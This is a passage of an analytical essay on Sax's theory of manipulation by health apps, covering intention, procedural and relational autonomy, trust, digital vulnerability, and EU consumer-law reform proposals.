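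### When nobody meant to manipulate

Sax's focus on environments also changes what Sax means by intention. In the dissertation, Sax requires only that a company intentionally designed its app in such a way that it can be reasonably sure of manipulating some users, not that it meant to manipulate each one. In the article, Sax writes that health apps that indiscriminately optimize for engagement "knowingly introduce and accept the risk" of manipulating their users. Meaning to do something, being fairly sure of doing it and accepting a risk of doing it are different states of mind, and lawyers often treat them differently.

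The difference matters when software makes the choices. Suppose the developers of a meditation app let a program decide when to send reminders and what to write in them, and set it to maximize renewals. After a few months, the program is sending people who sleep badly a message at eleven at night saying that their progress is slipping. The message works very well, though nobody at the company chose it or knows about it.

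If manipulation must be intended, there is none here. If accepting a risk is enough, the answer depends on what the developers knew when they switched the program on. Sax thinks that optimizing for engagement naturally leads to finding and targeting people's exploitable characteristics, so developers who know their trade could hardly claim to be surprised, even if they had no particular user in mind. A small firm that bought the program and expected it only to find a convenient hour for messages would have a better excuse, but would lose it if it kept the late-night messages running after a complaint revealed them.

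Sax needs this weaker standard because companies could otherwise escape the charge of manipulation by never checking what their software has learned. But the standard fits poorly with the claim that a manipulator must intend to turn the target into a pawn, and Sax should probably drop that claim for environments. The example fits Klenk's account more easily because the developers want renewals and don't care whether the reminders show anyone a reason to meditate. Cardiff University's *Unpacking Manipulation for the Digital Age* (2024), which introduces a later version called the "indifference account", warns that generative AI makes this kind of unwitting manipulation more likely.

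European law is unclear about whether manipulation must be intended. Sax reports that a recital of the EU's AI Act makes the provider's intention irrelevant if manipulative AI practices result in harm, while the prohibition itself mentions "purposefully manipulative" techniques. Sax argues that a legal requirement to prove actual and intentional manipulation in each case would be very hard to meet, because companies can manipulate at scale and partly out of sight. Sax suggests examining how companies design and run their digital environments, and whether we can reasonably expect the result to manipulate some users.

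For the meditation app, a regulator could ask what the developers set the program to maximize, which data they gave it, and whether they looked at the messages it sent. Users would not have to prove what went on in their minds. But the answers are in the company's records, which is one reason Sax and his co-authors also want to reverse the burden of proof.

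## How manipulation damages autonomy, and what Sax would change

A person steered into a subscription loses some money, but Sax agrees with Susser and colleagues that the deeper harm is to the person's autonomy, meaning their ability to live by their own decisions. To explain that harm, Sax combines two accounts of autonomy that philosophers often treat as rivals.

### Procedural and relational autonomy

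Procedural autonomy is self-government judged by how a person reaches decisions. The person must be competent, which means able to weigh their options and decide which of their desires to act on. Those desires must also be authentic, or truly their own.

Sax illustrates both with Jenn, who pays for the premium version of the workout tracker Strava. She can explain her decision by saying that tracking motivates her, that she has looked into what the app offers, and that she trusts the company with her data. If Strava had worked out that she tracks things compulsively and aimed its offers at that compulsion, she would still be thinking clearly, but she would be acting on an impulse she doesn't identify with. Sax doubts that her decision would then be autonomous enough.

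Philosophers disagree about what makes a desire someone's own. Some ask whether the person endorses it on reflection. John Christman asks what the person thinks of the way the desire arose, and whether they would resist that process if they could. The two tests can give different results. A user may wholeheartedly endorse a wish to count every calorie but be appalled to learn how an app produced it. Sax mentions both tests without choosing between them.

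Relational autonomy is the view that self-government depends on social relations that let people see themselves as able to decide. Its defenders object that procedural accounts seem to be based on an ideal of a self-sufficient individual who doesn't exist. People learn to make decisions from parents, teachers and friends, and keep relying on others afterwards. Joel Anderson and Axel Honneth argue that people need recognition from others to develop the self-trust, self-respect and self-esteem that deciding for oneself requires.

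Sax defines autonomy procedurally and uses the relational theories to explain how people gain, exercise and lose it. Some relational theorists go further, including Marina Oshana, who makes decent social conditions part of the definition, so that people in bad enough conditions lack autonomy whatever they do. Sax finds this too demanding. Someone who grows up in an abusive home under a dictatorship will find it harder to become autonomous, but may still manage it. A hermit who truly wants to live alone also counts as fully autonomous.

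This combination is sensible, but if relationships matter to autonomy as causes, then the claim that an app weakens its users' autonomy over the years is a causal claim and needs evidence.

### Two kinds of harm

The first harm is to a single decision. In *Optimization of What?*, Sax writes that successful manipulators bypass their targets' capacity to deliberate autonomously. For example, someone might subscribe at the end of a bad day because an offer played on an insecurity, without ever considering whether they wanted the subscription.

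The second harm builds up over time. Sax asks whether an app run to maximize sales is the kind of place where people come to see themselves as competent to decide about their own health. Someone who has consulted a calorie counter before every meal for two years may no longer trust their own sense of hunger, even if no single notification tricked them. Sax imagines a supportive app that would help users find out what they want, encourage them to reflect and experiment, and hold their attention only as much as was good for them. Sax says that popular for-profit apps tend to be "cynical optimization systems" instead, though people can still use them without losing much autonomy.

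Sax mostly raises this second harm as a question. The Australian women's fear of becoming too controlled when they used food-tracking apps is suggestive, but it doesn't show that they became worse at making decisions. To show that, researchers would have to follow users for a long time and compare them with similar people who never installed the app. The harm also isn't specific to manipulation, since a charity's well-intentioned calorie counter could leave someone just as unsure of their own hunger.

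### Manipulating people through their reasons

According to Sax, manipulation does harm because it bypasses deliberation. But bypassing deliberation isn't one of the four conditions in the definition, so an influence could meet all four and leave the target's deliberation intact. Philosophers such as Moti Gorin and Robert Noggle have pointed out that manipulators often work *through* people's reasons.

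Suppose a man writes in his fitness app's exercise diary that his father has died of a heart attack. The app waits a week and then shows him accurate figures on exercise and heart disease, next to an offer for a coached training plan. The company acts deliberately and for profit, targets a fear it has inferred, and doesn't tell him why the figures appeared that week. He still deliberates well, checking the figures and comparing prices before he decides that the plan is worth the money.

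The case of Jenn shows that Sax can appeal to more than bypassing deliberation. Jenn deliberates too, and the problem is the desire she starts from. But the man's wish not to die as his father did is entirely his own.

Sax could reply that grief distorted the customer's judgement. That will often be true, but if he would have made the same decision a year later, it is hard to say how his autonomy was harmed. A better reply draws on Sax's claim, in the same passage of *Optimization of What?*, that manipulators treat people as instruments and not as people capable of deciding for themselves. The fitness company treats its customer this way however well he reasons.

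On this reply, though, the company has failed to respect the man's autonomy but has not necessarily damaged it. In 2019, Michael Klenk and Jeff Hancock raised doubts about tying manipulation to a loss of autonomy, and cases like this one support their doubts. Sax would do better to claim that manipulation always disrespects autonomy and often damages it. That claim would also suit Sax's focus on whole environments, because we can find evidence of disrespect in how a company designs its app.

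### The same data and the same trust

A woman wants to lose weight but gives in to snacks most afternoons. She sets an app to send her a reminder at four o'clock, when the craving usually comes. The reminder restricts her a little, but Sax thinks it can enhance her autonomy because it helps her act on the desire she cares about more. Joseph Heath and Joel Anderson call this kind of arrangement an "extended will".

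Suppose the company instead uses her food diary to identify her cravings and has the app send her an offer for a premium plan at four o'clock. She chose the reminder for a purpose of her own, but the company sends the offer to serve its own purpose, at the moment when she is least able to consider it.

Real apps often do both at once. Suppose the reminder she asked for also has a button for buying the premium plan, and the company tests two wordings on 1,000 users each. With the first, 600 users skip their snack and 10 subscribe. With the second, 500 skip it and 40 subscribe. A company that keeps the second wording has put sales ahead of its users' goal, even though half of them still skipped the snack. If the first wording had done better on both counts, a company that cared about its users and one that cared only about sales would both have kept it, and users could not have told the two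 companies apart. A company's choice shows its motives only when the two goals conflict, and the evidence of such a conflict is in the company's own test results.

Sax calls the line between support and manipulation vague and describes what lies on either side instead of trying to locate it. Sax says that targeting people's weaknesses is generally unproblematic when an app's only goal is to help its users manage their health autonomously. Few if any popular apps meet that standard, and many fall in between, with some features that manipulate and others that help, or features that manipulate only some users.

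A supportive app must also be open enough for users to make an informed choice. Sax allows the app to use techniques it doesn't fully explain, provided it tells users beforehand that it will. The woman could then agree to let the app vary its reminders without telling her how.

Trust can also be used either to help people or to exploit them. Sax follows the philosopher Philip Nickel in distinguishing trust, which is a state of mind, from trustworthiness. Designers can get people to trust a product that isn't trustworthy. Sax gives the example of a mental health chatbot, which may be able to help people more if they trust it, because they may tell a machine things they would be ashamed to tell another person. If what they disclose is then used for marketing without their having been clearly told, their trust has been betrayed, even though the conversations could be the same as those with a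 trustworthy chatbot. Sax adds that the seriousness of a betrayal depends on what was at stake. Betraying someone's deepest fears is more serious than dropping a sandwich they asked you to hold.

Sax's use of encapsulated interests leaves a difficulty unresolved. The idea comes from Russell Hardin, who used it to explain why trust can be reasonable. On Hardin's account, I can trust you if you want to keep our relationship going and therefore have your own reasons to look after my interests. Sax uses the idea to describe how manipulators disregard people. But a chatbot company that wants to keep its subscribers could claim to be trustworthy in Hardin's sense, and Sax declines to say what trustworthiness is. The best answer available to Sax is that the company has reason to behave well only as long as subscribers would notice a betrayal and leave, and they cannot see what happens to their confessions.

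### From personal weakness to digital vulnerability

Sax held in the dissertation that apps can create weaknesses as well as find them. In 2022, Helberger, Sax and colleagues built a theory around this idea in response to the UCPD. The directive's usual test is how a commercial practice affects an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect, with an exception for groups who are especially vulnerable because of infirmity, age or credulity.

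The four authors argue that this division doesn't fit digital markets. They define digital vulnerability as a susceptibility that all consumers share and that arises from the design of digital markets, ongoing relations with sellers, and data. A company that holds a profile of what persuades a customer has made that customer vulnerable even if it never uses the profile. The authors call such a vulnerability "dispositional" while it is only potential and "occurrent" once it materializes.

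One of their examples is the game Pokémon Go, in which players collect virtual creatures by walking around with their phones. Some creatures hatch from eggs in incubators, which players can buy. The game's developer, Niantic, can change which creatures the eggs contain, see how incubator sales respond, and then offer a discount alongside the most popular creatures. After a few months, a player may well have a particular weakness for incubators that they didn't have before installing the game.

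If everyone is vulnerable, however, the word may no longer identify the people who most need protection. The political theorist Alyson Cole argued that universal theories of vulnerability in general obscure the needs of specific groups. Helberger and colleagues reply that shared vulnerability doesn't imply equal risk. A user who understands the technology is less likely to be misled than a naive one, and different people respond to different tricks.

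The reply shows that the theory is consistent, but it doesn't show that the universal concept helps anyone decide whom to protect first. The authors also write that few consumers enter digital markets already vulnerable simply because of their personal characteristics. That is hard to reconcile with Sax's own discussion of people with eating disorders, who may be in danger from a calorie counter as soon as they install it.

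The universal concept of vulnerability is more useful for deciding what to ask of companies. Under the average-consumer test, a company can defend a design by arguing that a reasonably careful person would have seen through it. That defence is much weaker if the design itself makes careful people vulnerable. Regulators would still need the older, narrower concept to set priorities and decide who needs extra help.

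### What Sax would change in the law

Sax's proposals respond to gaps in two existing laws. The rules on misleading practices in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deal mainly with the information that traders give or withhold. In the 2025 encyclopedia entry, Sax finds more promise in the directive's rules on aggressive practices, which cover traders who exploit a position of power to put pressure on consumers. But in 2018 an adviser to the EU's highest court proposed that "pressure" must force the consumer into a contract, which a well-timed notification does not do.

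The other law, the Digital Services Act (DSA), regulates online services. Its Article 25 prohibits interfaces that deceive or manipulate users in a way that impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, the DSA doesn't define manipulation. Article 25 also doesn't apply to practices that the UCPD covers, so it adds less if the UCPD turns out to cover a lot of manipulation.

Albert and colleagues object in their May 2026 brief that both laws focus on particular decisions, while the problem is the design of the whole service. They blame a "structural misalignment" of interests, in which providers want users' time, attention and money, while users have an interest in developing and exercising their autonomy. Infinite scrolling and autoplay result from this misalignment. A user who loses an hour to autoplay every evening may never make a decision that a court could examine.

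Their main proposal is to ban "hostile and unfair design", which serves the provider at the expense of users' autonomy. They would also add specific manipulative and addictive practices to the UCPD's blacklist, and state explicitly that exploiting digital vulnerability breaches a trader's duty of professional diligence.

The brief also proposes reversing the burden of proof, but describes this in two ways. In a passage quoted from an earlier report that Sax co-wrote, traders must explain themselves and disclose evidence once there is some indication of an unfair practice. In the closing list of demands, traders must show that their designs do not exploit vulnerability, and no prior indication is mentioned. The first version is easier to defend because it would let a regulator who noticed that an app's offers clustered late at night demand the test results behind them, without making a small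 developer whom nobody suspected prove its innocence.

*A Right to Constructive Optimization*, a 2025 paper that Sax co-wrote, goes beyond prohibition. It is about recommender systems, the software that chooses what people see on the largest platforms. The paper argues that these platforms perform a public function, so people are entitled, as citizens and not just as consumers, to demand that the platforms respect their interests when optimizing. Drawing on the philosopher Iris Marion Young, it names self-determination and self-development as values that recommenders should promote. In the dissertation, Sax had denied that companies must promote autonomy as much as possible. The two positions are compatible if only the largest platforms have the stronger duty, but this depends on their having a public function, which would be much harder to claim for a meditation app.

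The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. It would replace the UCPD with a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add nearly twenty fairly specific obligations on digital fairness, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Telecompaper's *EU proposes Digital Fairness Act to protect online shoppers* reports that it would ban "dark patterns", interface designs that push consumers into purchases, and make digital contracts easier to cancel. The European Parliament and the Council still have to approve the Act.

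In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) find many valuable ideas in the proposal but question its scope, its coherence and how well it would protect consumers. Specific obligations are easier to enforce than a general ban on hostile design. But if Sax is right that companies keep whatever works rather than starting from a set of techniques, they will look for designs the obligations don't mention.

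### Is the concept of manipulation still necessary?

The proposed ban on hostile design doesn't mention manipulation and covers more than manipulation. Autoplay works in plain sight and in the same way for everyone, so it is doubtful whether it meets Sax's conditions on targeting and concealment. It could still be hostile design, in which case a regulator could act against it without settling the disputes about hiddenness.

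Sax's remarks on power in the dissertation suggest a different foundation for the ban. Sax draws on the republican tradition in political philosophy, associated with Philip Pettit, which holds that someone who *can* interfere in another person's life has power over that person, even without interfering. This fits the claim that an unused profile already makes a customer vulnerable. On this view, the problem with many digital environments is that companies hold this power at all, and manipulation is only one way of using it.

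But misaligned interests are normal in commerce. A supermarket that puts the milk at the back so that shoppers walk past everything else also uses design to serve its own interests. Under Sax's definition, a company manipulates people only if it targets their exploitable characteristics and keeps quiet about it. Without those conditions, the phrase "at the expense of their autonomy" has to separate hostile design from ordinary selling. A court would then need to know how much loss of autonomy is too much, and Sax's account of the slower harm doesn't yet provide a measure. The concept of manipulation therefore remains useful for identifying one clear kind of hostile design, even if the law should not always require proof of manipulation.
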